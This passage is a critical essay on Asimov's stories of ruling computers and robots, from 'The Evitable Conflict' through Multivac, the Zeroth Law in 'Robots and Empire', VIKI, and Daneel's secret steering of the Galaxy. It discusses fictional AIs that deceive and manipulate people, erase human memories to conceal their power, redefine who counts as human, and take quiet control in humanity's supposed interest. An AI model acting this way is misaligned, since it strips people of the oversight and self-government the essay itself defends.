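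They model a firm, such as a chain of cafés, with a headquarters and N local managers. If local knowledge cannot leave the managers' heads, the firm does better when the managers own the cafés. If it can, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and K is the number of cafés headquarters can track. The last term, α (alpha), is the share of the effort's value that remains when the manager works without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can track only 10 of them, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If it can track all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. The Machines track every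 industry on Earth, so their K is enormous.

Their real examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain whose central computer in the 1980s sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one, a description that would also fit Ching's job.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could also flow the other way. Head offices have tacit knowledge too, and AI might give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasting skill of a large chain. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. His reply draws attention to Asimov's assumption that there are only four Machines and no private person has one. With his own machine, Vrasayana might have predicted the rival iodine plant.

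The Cosmos Institute essay makes a different objection, that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one only after that. A planner can experiment too, and the Eastern Region introduces new strains of yeast every month. But if an executive thinks the Machine is wrong about a product and makes more of it than advised, the Machine, by Calvin's account, allows for his disobedience in its next advice and cancels it out. It would have cancelled out Morita's decision to launch the Walkman in the same way.

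A fair test between planners and markets is hard to build. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) examined a simulation of small artificial economies in which a planner outperformed two kinds of market. The planner's average loss, a combined score for unmet needs, inequality and other failures, was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner, which has information about how the industries supply one another that the firms don't use. In a typical simulated world, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Calvin makes a similar assumption when she infers from the First Law that the Machines must mean well.

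AI has not ended the debate over central planning. DBx (2026), a blogger who sides with markets, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as citing Hayek and arguing that more intelligence would not rescue central planning. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make planning succeed, but holds that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks. Acemoglu's objection is harder for Calvin to answer, because it applies even if she is right about the economics.

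### The growing waste

The Eastern Region's waste figures are also relevant to how well the Machines understand the economy. Waste may have grown almost a hundredfold as a share of output, while the yeast industry grew twentyfold. If the Region's total output also grew twentyfold, which Ching doesn't say, annual waste would be up to 2,000 times what it was.

Wasting only a tenth of one per cent would still be an excellent result for any real government. But it is odd that the percentage has risen, since growth alone would leave it the same. Ching blames complexity, and he may be right, because twenty times as many products would make about 400 times as many possible pairs of products that could affect each other. He blames the layoffs at Tientsin on shifting tastes, which are also the kind of change that Hayek thought planners underestimated.

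If Calvin is right that the Machines are making errors only to weaken the Society for Humanity, the errors should mostly stop once its members have lost their power. If the economy is becoming too varied for the Machines to follow, waste should keep growing. Asimov gives no later figures, and the waste figure would not include a product that nobody was able to try.

### How readers have taken the ending

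In his study *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who lived under a planned economy, praised the story's central idea as valuable for thinking about the future. Stoddard calls the story almost a dramatised essay and thinks Asimov accepted its planned economy as desirable. In his reading, the robots are more than symbols of a socialist government because their computing power makes socialism work. Lange made nearly the same claim about real computers seventeen years after the story appeared.

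Googe (2017) is more approving still. In *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, Googe describes the Machines as ideal governors whose takeover is slow and gentle. Googe contrasts them with VIKI, the computer that tries to enslave humanity in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, and suggests that the Machines' concern for humanity as a whole guards against this. But VIKI also claims to be protecting humanity as a whole. It differs from the Machines mainly in using force, and it is the film's villain.

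Googe also cites the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's warning that people must not hand their responsibility for the world to their own creations. Googe thinks Calvin meets this standard because she judges the Machines from long experience and knowledge. Yet she uses that judgment to persuade the one official investigating them to leave them alone.

*Hayek vs. Asimov*, a libertarian essay, criticises the Foundation novels, in which experts guide history by predicting it. It objects to the belief that those who know how society should work ought to rule. Hayek called such beliefs "fatal conceits". Calvin holds a version of this belief, but she would have machines rule because she has so little faith in people.

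Deseret News says Asimov leaves the verdict to the reader, since Byerley calls the Machines' rule horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful. Calvin is a little less certain than that; she replies to Byerley's "How horrible!" with "Perhaps how wonderful!" In the closing lines of *I, Robot*, set five years later, she drops the "perhaps" and tells a reporter that robots now "stand between mankind and destruction".

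## Asimov's second thoughts in the computer stories of 1955 to 1975

Asimov returned to the ruling computer many times in the twenty-five years after "The Evitable Conflict", and he seldom gave Calvin's answer again. In most of these stories the computer is Multivac, named in imitation of UNIVAC, an early commercial machine. Multivac's size and powers vary, and the stories don't share a single history, but each keeps something of the 1950 arrangement and changes one condition, such as whether people vote or whether the computer works. Everyone in them already knows that Multivac is powerful.

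### One voter

On election night in 1952, UNIVAC forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide from a small fraction of the returns. In "Franchise" (1955), set in the United States of 2008, the computer Multivac has most of the facts about economic and political conditions. It can't measure every influence on the public mood, so it picks one representative person to question. For this election it picks Norman Muller, a shop clerk in Indiana. The economist Tyler Cowen notes, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), that Muller's answers and the computer's own estimate are enough to settle the result, so nobody needs to vote.

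Candidates still campaign. The University of Sydney's *'Franchise' (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025) describes three hours of questions on topics such as the price of eggs and how much Muller spends on gasoline. Nobody asks him which candidate he prefers, and afterwards the officials won't tell him who has won.

Multivac must be getting nearly all of its result from the data it already holds, and using Muller to fill in a missing value. He can't be a sample in the pollster's sense, because if 52 per cent of voters favour one candidate, a single voter picked at random will point to the wrong winner 48 times in 100, and even a random sample of a thousand will do so about one time in ten.

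"The responsibility is too great," Muller tells his wife beforehand, a line The Forward quotes in an article about undecided voters. But he has very little to be responsible for. He may affect the result far more than an ordinary voter does, yet he lacks even the ordinary voter's tiny share in the decision, because he can't know which answer about eggs helps which candidate.

One important part of voting survives, because a government that people dislike will still lose office if Multivac calculates correctly. But no votes are counted afterward to check the calculation, as they are with a pollster's forecast, so nobody could show that Multivac had chosen the wrong president. Multivac would also calculate the result of an election in which one party promised to scrap it.

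Asimov Reviews, a criticism site, finds the same paternalism in the story and in "The Evitable Conflict", a belief that well-programmed computers can look after people's future better than people can. The story can also be read as satire, because Muller makes no choice all day yet ends it very proud of having exercised the nation's free franchise.

### A ruler that wants to stop

In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), people have given Multivac their secrets as well as their votes. It uses detailed records on every adult to predict crimes, which officials then prevent. Serious crime has almost vanished, and the officials hope to have Multivac work on disease next.

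One day Multivac predicts a crime that the officials keep secret, and they put a man named Joseph Manners under house arrest. They won't tell him what crime he is expected to commit, and he has no idea. The danger keeps rising after the arrest. Multivac includes children in their father's record, and the person to watch is really Manners's teenage son, Ben. Ben goes to a public Multivac booth to ask how he can help his father. Multivac gives him directions that would lead him to destroy Multivac without understanding what he was doing. Officials stop him just in time.

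The arrest was therefore a step towards the crime, since Ben would have had no reason to visit the booth if his father had been free. One official, Ali Othman, works out that Multivac arranged the whole thing, and when he asks it what it wants for itself, it replies that it wants to die.

Calvin had reasoned that the Machines must protect themselves because humanity needs them. This Multivac is just as necessary, but it wants to die. It has dealt with everybody's troubles for years, and nobody asked about its own until Othman did. The four questions about self-government concern only the governed, but here the ruler hasn't agreed to the arrangement either, and it can't resign. This may also wrong Multivac, and it endangers the people, who have arranged their lives around a well-meaning ruler that nearly abandoned them without warning. Multivac also steered a boy by deception, so a ruler that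 everyone knows about can still use hidden methods to get something people would refuse.

### The men behind the machine

In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the computer is no longer competent. Earth has defeated an enemy from another star, and the public credits Multivac. After the victory, three leaders confess to one another. John Henderson, the chief programmer, thought the incoming data unreliable and corrected it by intuition. Max Jablonsky knew that Multivac was not working properly, so he adjusted its results by intuition too. The reports that reached Lamar Swift, who made the final decisions, were therefore a "manmade interpretation of manmade data", a phrase quoted in Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021). Swift had never trusted the reports and made the hard decisions by tossing a coin.

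Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) calls the story a light one, built almost like a joke, about serious matters such as personal accountability. The people of Earth believed that a computer was directing the war, but one man was making the decisions by tossing a coin. Neither the public nor Henderson and Jablonsky knew this, so the public couldn't have blamed him for a defeat.

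The victory doesn't show whether the method was any good. If the war had depended on ten choices, each with one right and one wrong option, flipping a coin would have got all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. Either Swift was extremely lucky or his choices mattered less than everyone assumed. The public will presumably trust Multivac even more in the next war.

Clarke notes that each man kept quiet for the sake of morale, even with the other two. Officials in the world of "The Evitable Conflict" would have the same motive. Byerley believes that peace depends on public confidence in the Machines, and an official who agrees has a strong reason to hide any fault he finds, even if he isn't corrupt. Several such officials, each covering up one fault, could keep the world obeying a machine that had stopped working.

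### Who counts as human

The First Law contains two terms that Asimov left undefined, "harm" and "human being". "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) is about the second. More than a century after Calvin's death, Earth doesn't allow robots, and the company that makes them is two years from liquidation. Its research director, Keith Harriman, wants a robot that people would accept, which means one that can tell a sensible order from a foolish one. Clarke quotes the question of whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent man who doesn't know what his order will lead to. Older robots had avoided such judgments. If they couldn't protect everyone, they saved the larger number.

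Harriman gives the problem to a robot called George Ten, who asks to discuss it with an earlier model, George Nine. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot must obey a human being who is fit by mind, character and knowledge to give the order.
2. Bodily shape has nothing to do with this fitness, so a robot should disregard it.
3. Of all the individuals George Ten has met, George Nine is among the fittest.
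4. So George Nine is a human being in the sense that matters, and so is George Ten.

Harriman needs something like the first step, because a household robot that obeyed a toddler would be dangerous. The mistake comes later, when a test of who may give orders becomes a test of who is human. A toddler is unfit to command a robot, but the robot should still pull her out of a fire. The First and Second Laws both use the term "human being", so a robot that narrows its meaning to ignore a child's orders may also give less weight to the child's safety. Countries that once restricted the vote to educated men of property also began with a claim about who was fit to decide, and everyone else's interests tended to suffer.

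The Georges also solve the company's commercial problem by proposing robot animals, beginning with a bird that controls pests. According to TV Tropes' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, such a robot can do without the Three Laws because it is too small and specialised to hurt anyone, needs to obey only a recall signal, and is cheap to replace. The official who represents Earth's distrust of robots is soon persuaded. The two Georges, who now rank themselves above their makers, can wait while people get used to the animals and lose their fear of robots in general. Writing Atlas' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* describes the plan as a trick to make humans replace the natural world with robots bit by bit. Humans will approve each step without knowing its purpose.

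The Georges haven't broken the Three Laws as they understand them, so humans can no longer rely on Calvin's assurance that the Laws keep robots on their side. Asimov Reviews dislikes the anti-robot feeling of the ending but considers the story Asimov's most careful treatment of what happens when robots redefine "human being". TV Tropes reports that when someone asked Asimov why he had written a story so unlike his others, he replied, "I can do one if I want to."

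### What became of the Machines

The 1974 story also refers back to the four Machines of "The Evitable Conflict". According to TV Tropes, they had solved Earth's ecological crises, but people had nevertheless become more hostile to robots. Readers commonly add that the Machines then shut themselves down because they had concluded that people's dependence on them was itself a harm. TV Tropes does not mention the shutdown, so it is less certain than the rest.

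In the 1950 story, Calvin supposed that the Machines saw their own loss as the great danger to humanity. If the common account of their withdrawal is right, they no longer thought so, and must have decided that the economy could manage without them and that staying would do more damage than leaving. Williamson's humanoids would never have left for that reason. The withdrawal also weakens the fear that the Machines would keep power forever.

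The Machines' departure doesn't show that people had regained control, though, because the Machines chose when and why to leave, just as they had chosen whom to ruin. In his later novels, Asimov used the idea of robots that withdraw so that people can grow again.

### The man who switched it off

"The Life and Times of Multivac" first appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 1975. In a preface to the 1976 reprint in *Creative Computing*, Asimov said that he had set the story centuries ahead, after a catastrophe, to make the question of man versus machine "stark and simple". In the story, computers have saved the survivors and merged into Multivac. Served by millions of robots, five million people live in perfect comfort, and many of them live past eighty.

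Multivac lets people say whatever they like, because it considers talk unimportant, and prevents or punishes only acts. People need its permission to have children and to take up a life's work. When Simon Hines tries to smash one of its outlets, Multivac tries him without prosecution or defence and suspends his right to work for two years. Asimov remarks that human judges would have been quicker, less fair and more brutal.

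Ronald Bakst, a designer of mathematical games, gives evidence against Hines. This disgusts the Congress, a self-appointed group of fourteen dissidents to which Bakst once belonged. The group sends Noreen, his former companion, to tell him so. Bakst defends Multivac by pointing out that people now live long, secure and happy lives. "We live worthlessly now," Noreen answers. She has no wish to return to the twentieth century, but thinks people could direct the robots, farms and factories themselves, well enough at first and better with practice. When Bakst says that people have work of their own choosing, she replies that they may choose it only as long as it is unimportant.

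Her complaint is about the fourth question of self-government, whether people's own choices determine how they live together. Multivac's tolerance of free speech doesn't resolve it, because the Congress can discuss anything but its decisions have no effect.

Bakst has been deceiving everyone. He left the Congress because it only talked, and has spent years earning Multivac's trust. He brings it a problem about combinations of genes. Multivac objects that a human cell has six billion genes with about 50 variations each, so the number of combinations would be roughly ten billion digits long. (Real human cells have far fewer genes.) Bakst says that probabilities could narrow the search, and suggests using the results to breed a more contented humanity. Multivac can't resist, because its ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and nothing would make people happier than accepting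 Multivac. It gives the problem so much of its attention that it leaves only a minimum for running the world.

If Multivac solved the problem, its rule would become permanent, because nobody would be born who could object to it. The humanoids had used surgery for the same purpose. But Bakst has also proved that any network like Multivac must have at least one point where a single break will spread until everything fails. He walks up to that point in Denver, which Multivac would normally let nobody approach, and pulls a joint apart. The computer's soft noise stops. Bakst tells the fourteen members of the Congress, watching by video, that it can never be rebuilt and that he has given them their freedom. When nobody answers, he asks, "Isn't that what you want?" and the story ends.

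Some of the dissidents may never have wanted freedom and only enjoyed demanding it, which was safe as long as nobody could deliver it. Asimov describes them as stupefied, but a few seconds of shock are a poor guide to what people want. They may want freedom and still be frightened by its sudden arrival, with good reason. The robots are still working, but nobody alive has ever had to direct them, and a mistake could now kill people. Noreen had expected people to learn with practice, and they haven't had any.

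Bakst also made the decision alone. He lied to the Congress, gave it no chance to refuse, and left no way to reverse what he had done. He may have had no alternative, since Multivac could have found out if anyone else had known. Even so, people had no vote on ending Multivac's rule, just as they had none on the rule itself. The rest of the five million don't know yet, and will find out when they next ask Multivac a question.

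## The Zeroth Law in "Robots and Empire", 1985

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), published ten years after "The Life and Times of Multivac", two robots settle the fate of the Earth without telling the people who live there. The novel connects Asimov's robot stories with his older novels about a Galactic Empire. It also gives the name "Zeroth Law" to the rule about humanity that Calvin had guessed at in 1950.

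One of the robots, R. Daneel Olivaw, looks exactly like a man (the R stands for "robot"). Asimov introduced him in *The Caves of Steel* (1953) as the partner of a New York detective, Elijah Baley. The other, R. Giskard Reventlov, is an older model who can read and change minds. He gained this power by accident when Vasilia, the daughter of his maker, Han Fastolfe, experimented on his brain as a child without realising what she had done. Baley found out in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), and Giskard let him remember it but made him unable to tell anyone. When *Robots and Empire* begins, Baley has been dead for about 160 years, and only Daneel shares the secret.

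### What robots did to the Spacers

The earlier novels contrast two human societies. The Spacers live for centuries on fifty rich planets, each with about a hundred million people, and robots do most of their work. Earth's eight billion people live in huge enclosed cities, fear the open air and distrust robots. In *The Caves of Steel*, a group of Spacers has concluded that its own civilisation is stagnating and that Earth's people should settle the Galaxy.

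Two centuries later this group seems to have been right. The emigrants from Earth, known as Settlers, outnumber the Spacers and allow no robots on their worlds. The Spacers have founded no new worlds. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, they didn't want to leave their comfortable homes and turned down the human-looking robots that could have built new worlds for them. The people of one Spacer planet, Solaria, have vanished and left their robots behind. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* concludes that robots made the Spacers lazy and soft, and contrasts this with the helpful robots of Asimov's first stories.

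But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robots. Spacers also live much longer than Settlers, so they have more to lose by taking risks, and they have plenty of room at home. Earth had few robots and had also stopped exploring, although the Spacers had forbidden its people to emigrate. The novels show more convincingly that comfort can weaken ambition than that robots always will.

Still, if robots can do this kind of damage, the First Law demands something new of them. Williamson's humanoids never counted the loss of a purpose as an injury. A robot that does count it must treat its own help as a possible harm. It can withdraw, or it can help in ways that nobody notices, so that people go on making an effort. (Earth Central, in Asher's later novels, also argues from stagnation.)

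Humans in the novels tried both methods first. Fastolfe drugged Baley to make him more suggestible while talking to him about the future of Earth and the Spacers. The Spacers then planned to leave Earth because their presence was hurting their own cause. Giskard continued the work, steering Earth's future before any law required him to. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he used his powers to encourage emigration, and reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make the planet's officials more favourable to emigration.

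### From a deathbed to a law

Daneel's reasoning starts from what Baley told him on his deathbed. Baley said that a person's work survives and becomes part of the totality of human lives, which he compared to a tapestry that grows more elaborate and more beautiful. "An individual life is one thread in the tapestry," he said, and he asked Daneel not to let the end of a single thread affect him. He then sent Daneel away, because watching a human die could have damaged him.

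Baley compared a life to a thread in a tapestry to comfort a friend. Daneel later takes the comparison to mean that the tapestry matters more than any thread. That doesn't follow from what Baley said, just as telling mourners that life goes on doesn't imply that someone may choose who dies.

On Solaria, a robot overseer built to look like a woman attacks Baley's descendant D.G. Baley in spite of the First Law. Daneel works out that her makers defined a human being as someone who speaks with a Solarian accent. According to Clarke, the novel's turning point comes when the robots reason about such cases. If human engineers can change what the First Law means by changing a definition, perhaps robots can change it too. The robot who begins to say so can't finish the sentence, because the thought nearly jams his brain.

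Daneel states the Zeroth Law in an argument with Vasilia, now a leading expert on robots. She has worked out what Giskard can do, wants him back, and threatens to destroy Daneel. Daneel answers that humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being, so there must be a law above the First. This Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity, or to stand by while humanity comes to harm. A robot still follows the other three Laws in their original order, but only where they don't conflict with the Zeroth.

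As originally worded, the First Law had no exceptions. Earlier robots had bent it to save a greater number, usually people in plain view. Under the Zeroth Law, a robot may injure someone who threatens nobody in sight if it believes that humanity will be better off. Calvin had said that a Machine could do a person only minimal harm, but the new law sets no such limit. Daneel reasoned his way to the law himself, without an engineer putting it into his brain.

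There is a good case for a law like this. Clarke reports Asimov's point that a robot strictly following the First Law would protect one person even at the risk of the whole species' survival. Few people would want such a robot, which could not even break the arm of a man about to release a deadly virus.

Giskard is only half persuaded by the Zeroth Law, which puts humanity above any individual human, but this is enough for him to stop Vasilia. In his first use of the law, he erases her memory of his powers to keep them secret.

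### Can anyone point to humanity?

Vasilia objects to the new law as soon as she hears it. "Can you point to humanity?" she asks. A robot can see that it has hurt a man because he bleeds or cries out, so it can stop and do better next time. Harm to humanity has no such immediate sign and may take centuries to show. Giskard shares her worry and complains that the law deals with "vague groups and probabilities", while the First Law deals with particular people and certainties.

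He overstates the contrast. Clarke notes that harm to individuals is also a matter of probability, and that Asimov ignores this for the sake of the argument. A robot that pulls a child away from a tractor is estimating where the tractor will go, but only a few seconds ahead, and it soon learns whether it was right.

The robots later find an answer to Vasilia. A mind-reader on Earth can sense the combined hum of the planet's mental activity, so one can imagine a similar hum from the whole Galaxy that the robots could point to as humanity. A mind-reader might learn from it that humanity exists, and even what mood it is in, but not what will be good for it in three hundred years. Most of the people the robots hope to benefit have also not been born yet, so they contribute nothing to the hum.

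Clarke distinguishes two meanings of "humanity" that the image of the tapestry blurs. It can mean all human beings as individuals, or something over and above them, as people sometimes speak of the State. In the first sense, anything that ruins the lives of billions harms humanity unless it helps other people enough to make up for it. In the second, humanity might benefit even if billions of lives are ruined.

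### The dials at Three Mile Island

Kelden Amadiro, the most powerful politician on the Spacer planet Aurora, wants to destroy Earth, and his associate Levular Mandamus has found a way to do it. Earth's crust is unusually rich in uranium and thorium, and a device called a nuclear intensifier can speed up their radioactive decay until nobody can live on the surface. The two men set up their equipment at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the site of a 1979 nuclear accident that Earth's people have almost forgotten.

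As Fandom describes the scene, Mandamus and Amadiro quarrel over how to set the dials. Mandamus wants the process to take 150 to 200 years, which would give people time to leave and keep suspicion away from the Spacers. Amadiro wants to destroy Earth himself, and demands that Mandamus cut the time to about a tenth. He is threatening Mandamus with a blaster when Daneel and Giskard arrive. Giskard knocks Amadiro out with his mental powers and removes his memory of the affair.

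Mandamus, left alone with the robots, argues that the slow setting would do good. The Spacers would stop fearing Earth, and the Settlers would lose a planet they revere almost as a holy place, which holds them back. Privately, he expects the Settlers to break up and grow weak without it. Giskard thinks the good outcome is more likely. He lets Mandamus start the machine, then erases his memory too.

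Giskard knew that Earth would slowly become uninhabitable and that the fast setting would kill far more people than the slow one. He was guessing that people would leave in time, that the Settlers would do better without Earth, and that they would not spread through the Galaxy if Earth stayed habitable. The last guess looks doubtful, because they had been founding new worlds for two centuries. He was also hardly neutral, since he had secretly promoted emigration for much of that time.

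With Amadiro unconscious, Giskard could have stopped Mandamus as well and left Earth as it was. He did not have to choose between a fast death for the planet and a slow one. He harmed Earth's inhabitants and their descendants, who would have to leave or live with the radiation. He also harmed the two conspirators by altering their minds. Mandamus's hand was on the dial, which may have made the choice easier for Giskard. Clarke quotes a principle from *The Robots of Dawn* that a robot should count harm by action as worse than harm by inaction, other things being roughly equal.

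Asimov's earlier books had already established the outcome of Giskard's decision. *Pebble in the Sky* (1950) is set in the time of the Galactic Empire, on a radioactive Earth where people survive in a few clean areas. Readers had assumed a nuclear war, and critics objected that a war leaving so much radiation would have killed everyone at once. Giskard's decision gives the radiation a different cause. Readers of the older novels know that the Empire will come, which makes Giskard look wiser than his evidence justified, but they also know that some people never got away from Earth.

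### Why "more likely" may not be enough

Some invented figures show how much depends on his guess. Suppose that making Earth uninhabitable does 8 units of harm, one for every billion people who lose their home. If the Settlers then flourish, humanity gains 100 units compared with leaving Earth alone, and if they break up, it loses 100. Let p be the chance that they flourish:

expected result = 100 × p − 100 × (1 − p) − 8

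| Chance that the Settlers flourish | Expected result for humanity | What Giskard must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8 | Stop Mandamus |
| 52% | −4 | Stop Mandamus |
| 54% | 0 | Either |
| 60% | +12 | Let Mandamus go ahead |

If Giskard puts the chance of the good outcome at 52 per cent, that outcome is more likely than not, but he should still save the Earth. If he raises his guess to 60 per cent, the Zeroth Law forbids him to interfere, because saving the Earth would now count as harming humanity. Nobody can tell a 52 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance when the events are centuries away and will happen only once.

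Larger stakes make this worse. If the possible gain and loss are each 100,000 units instead of 100, the turning point falls from 54 per cent to 50.004 per cent, and the eight billion people on Earth barely affect the answer. Such stakes are not absurd in Asimov's universe, where the Empire will have quadrillions of inhabitants, and a single quadrillion is 125,000 times eight billion.

A more cautious robot could refuse to do definite harm for an uncertain benefit, even if the expected benefit outweighed the harm. The wording of the Zeroth Law doesn't settle which robot is right.

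Giskard has certainly let human beings come to harm, which breaks the First Law. Only a real benefit to humanity would excuse him, and he can't know whether there will be one. A choice between two equal harms would not have destroyed him. In a passage Clarke quotes, an advanced robot faced with such a choice picks one unpredictably and then follows it without question. But Giskard can't be sure that his choice was justified, and the contradiction shuts down his brain. Before it fails, he alters Daneel's brain to give Daneel the same powers, so that he can carry on as humanity's guardian.

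Giskard's death comes too late to help the Earth, though it could be taken for a safeguard, since it suggests that a robot can't do great harm on a guess and survive. It also removes the robot who doubted the Zeroth Law and leaves his powers to Daneel, who thought of it.

TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire* page lists this as a bittersweet ending. The critic David Langford, reviewing the novel for *White Dwarf* in 1987, thought the new law amounted roughly to saying that the end justifies the means, and that Asimov didn't seem even mildly worried about it. Langford is right about the law but a little hard on the novel, because Asimov has Vasilia raise a good objection to the law and makes that objection the cause of Giskard's death.

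### A takeover without force

In the second part of his study, published in 1994, Clarke argues that the old Laws gave robots a limited independence on human terms, while the revised Laws make them more likely to place themselves above people and look after them like parents. Daneel and Giskard adopt the Zeroth Law despite its difficulties because they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of dealing with those difficulties. They finally decide that choosing among human beings is not enough, and that "we must be able to shape". Clarke thinks this differs from the robot takeovers of earlier writers only in that the robots do not need force.

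Clarke also suggests that the robots will come to mean only themselves when they speak of humanity. That fits the two Georges of 1974 better than Daneel and Giskard. Clarke quotes a passage in which the robots of *Robots and Empire*, alarmed by narrow definitions like the one on Solaria, decide that every member of *Homo sapiens* is human. Their rule is dangerous even though they don't make the Georges' mistake.

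Part of the danger is that these robots can hide their rule so well, even from people who have discovered it. Clarke reasons that because people would be frightened to learn of a robot that reads minds, the Zeroth and First Laws allow the robot to make them forget. Calvin had also given distress as a reason for the Machines' silence, but the Machines could only withhold an explanation, and she and Byerley worked one out by talking it over. When Vasilia works out the truth about Giskard, he makes her forget it.

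When Clarke considers how robots might command other robots, he notes that democracies don't give anyone the final word. Even the most senior body must be open to review, and another body must be able to overrule it. Only Daneel is in a position to review Giskard's decision, and he invented the law that Giskard is following.

### VIKI

The film *I, Robot* (2004), directed by Alex Proyas, began as an unrelated murder mystery, and the studio later added Asimov's Laws and some of his names. In Chicago in 2035, a computer called VIKI runs the headquarters of the company that makes the world's robots and controls the newest models through a network. VIKI has concluded that people will eventually wipe themselves out unless someone stops them, and it takes the Three Laws to mean that it must protect humanity from itself. It tells the detective Del Spooner that "some humans must be sacrificed" and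 some freedoms given up.

VIKI makes the same inference as Daneel but acts on it by force. After preparing in secret, it sends its robots into the streets of American cities to impose a curfew and confine people to their homes, and they attack anyone who resists. Everyone can see what is happening, so people fight back. Spooner and the film's version of Susan Calvin reach VIKI's core with the help of Sonny, a robot whose maker left him free to disobey the Laws. Spooner destroys the computer, and the other robots immediately return to normal.

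Giskard is gentler than VIKI and, unlike it, doubts himself, yet humanity loses the whole Earth because of him. Earth's people face a slow rise in radiation rather than robots in the street whom they could fight. The two men who caused the radiation no longer remember doing so.

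## Daneel's secret guidance of the Galaxy, in novels of 1982 to 1999

After Giskard dies, Daneel can read and adjust human minds, but he has nobody to tell him when he is misusing the power. He keeps using it for nearly twenty thousand years. Asimov told this story in four late novels, which connect his robots to the *Foundation* series he began in 1942.

The early *Foundation* stories leave robots out. Their hero is Hari Seldon, a mathematician on Trantor, the capital of a Galactic Empire with some twenty-five million worlds. Seldon invents psychohistory, a mathematics that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. It tells him that the Empire will fall and that thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. He can't prevent the fall, but he can shorten the dark age to a thousand years by settling a colony of scholars, the Foundation, on the remote planet Terminus. The members of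 a secret Second Foundation, who can influence minds, keep his plan on course. The later novels put Daneel behind all of this. In the order of the story, they run as follows:

| Novel | Time | What Daneel does |
|---|---|---|
| *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) | Seldon's youth | Persuades Seldon to develop psychohistory |
| *Forward the Foundation* (1993) | The rest of Seldon's life | Hands his government post to Seldon and disappears |
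| *Foundation's Edge* (1982) | About five hundred years later | Stays hidden while Golan Trevize chooses the Galaxy's future |
| *Foundation and Earth* (1986) | Soon afterwards | Explains himself to Trevize on the Moon |

### The First Minister

In *Prelude to Foundation*, the young Seldon tells a conference on Trantor that psychohistory is possible in theory, though he doubts that anyone could use it. Emperor Cleon I takes an interest. A journalist named Chetter Hummin then warns Seldon that the Emperor's First Minister, Eto Demerzel, is hunting him, and moves him from one hiding place to the next. Hummin also convinces him that the Empire is dying and that only a working psychohistory can limit the damage. At the end, Seldon discovers that Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel. Dors Venabili, the historian who protects Seldon on the journey and later marries him, is a robot too.

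About half of the dangers were fake. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, an essay on the whole series, argues that Demerzel was really arranging a grand tour for a promising young academic. The tour worked because Trantor's 800 districts had very different ways of life, and Seldon came to see that he could test his theory on one planet before trying it on a Galaxy. Seldon carried on after he learned the truth, so he eventually agreed to the project knowing who was behind it, a chance that hardly anyone else in the Empire got.

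In *Forward the Foundation*, a populist politician called Joranum accuses Demerzel of being a robot. When a reporter asks Demerzel about it in public, he laughs, as Seldon has coached him to. Viewers decide that no robot could laugh like that, and Joranum's career is over. Stephen Byerley escaped the same charge by hitting a heckler, but Calvin never proved that Byerley was a robot, whereas Demerzel is one. Joranum is a demagogue, and the Empire may be better off without him, but he told the public the most important fact about its government, and Demerzel and Seldon tricked people into dismissing it.

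Demerzel then resigns, and Seldon succeeds him. Calvin had said that a good robot official would step down after a decent term. Daneel does leave office, but he is still guiding the Galaxy five centuries later.

The television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, has a female Demerzel who serves a line of cloned emperors and is the power behind their throne. The emperors know she is a robot, but their subjects don't. She too follows the Zeroth Law, as Looper's *Foundation Season 3* explains.

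### The limits Daneel sets himself

Daneel uses his powers sparingly. The First Law still restrains him, and damaging a mind harms its owner, so he prefers to strengthen inclinations people already have. According to *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, the robots set up a stable system and then try to intervene as little as possible, although the few humans who hear about it tend to find it oppressive.

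Daneel alone decides what the minimum adjustment to a person's mind is, and even a slight adjustment can have large effects if that person is powerful. Making an emperor slightly more trusting may give the Empire a different First Minister, whereas the same change in a farmer may lead him to pay too much for a cow.

Other people could not easily find out about Daneel's guidance either. When Trevize looks for Earth in *Foundation's Edge*, every reference to it has vanished from the great library on Trantor, and the evidence eventually points to the robots. According to the essay, even they probably could not have done this, since they would have had to find every book, film and trivia game that mentioned Earth on twenty-five million worlds. But if they did, people have lost the evidence they would need even to ask who governs them.

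Daneel's lifespan is one limit he did not choose. He has replaced his brain several times, and each new one is more complex and more fragile than the last. The first lasted ten thousand years, but the latest is failing after six hundred, and he can't design another. He hopes to gain some time by merging with the mind of Fallom, a child from Solaria, but he still needs an arrangement that will look after humanity without him.

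### Why psychohistory needs an ignorant public

Seldon's mathematics works only under two conditions. The population must be very large, and it must not know what psychohistory predicts.

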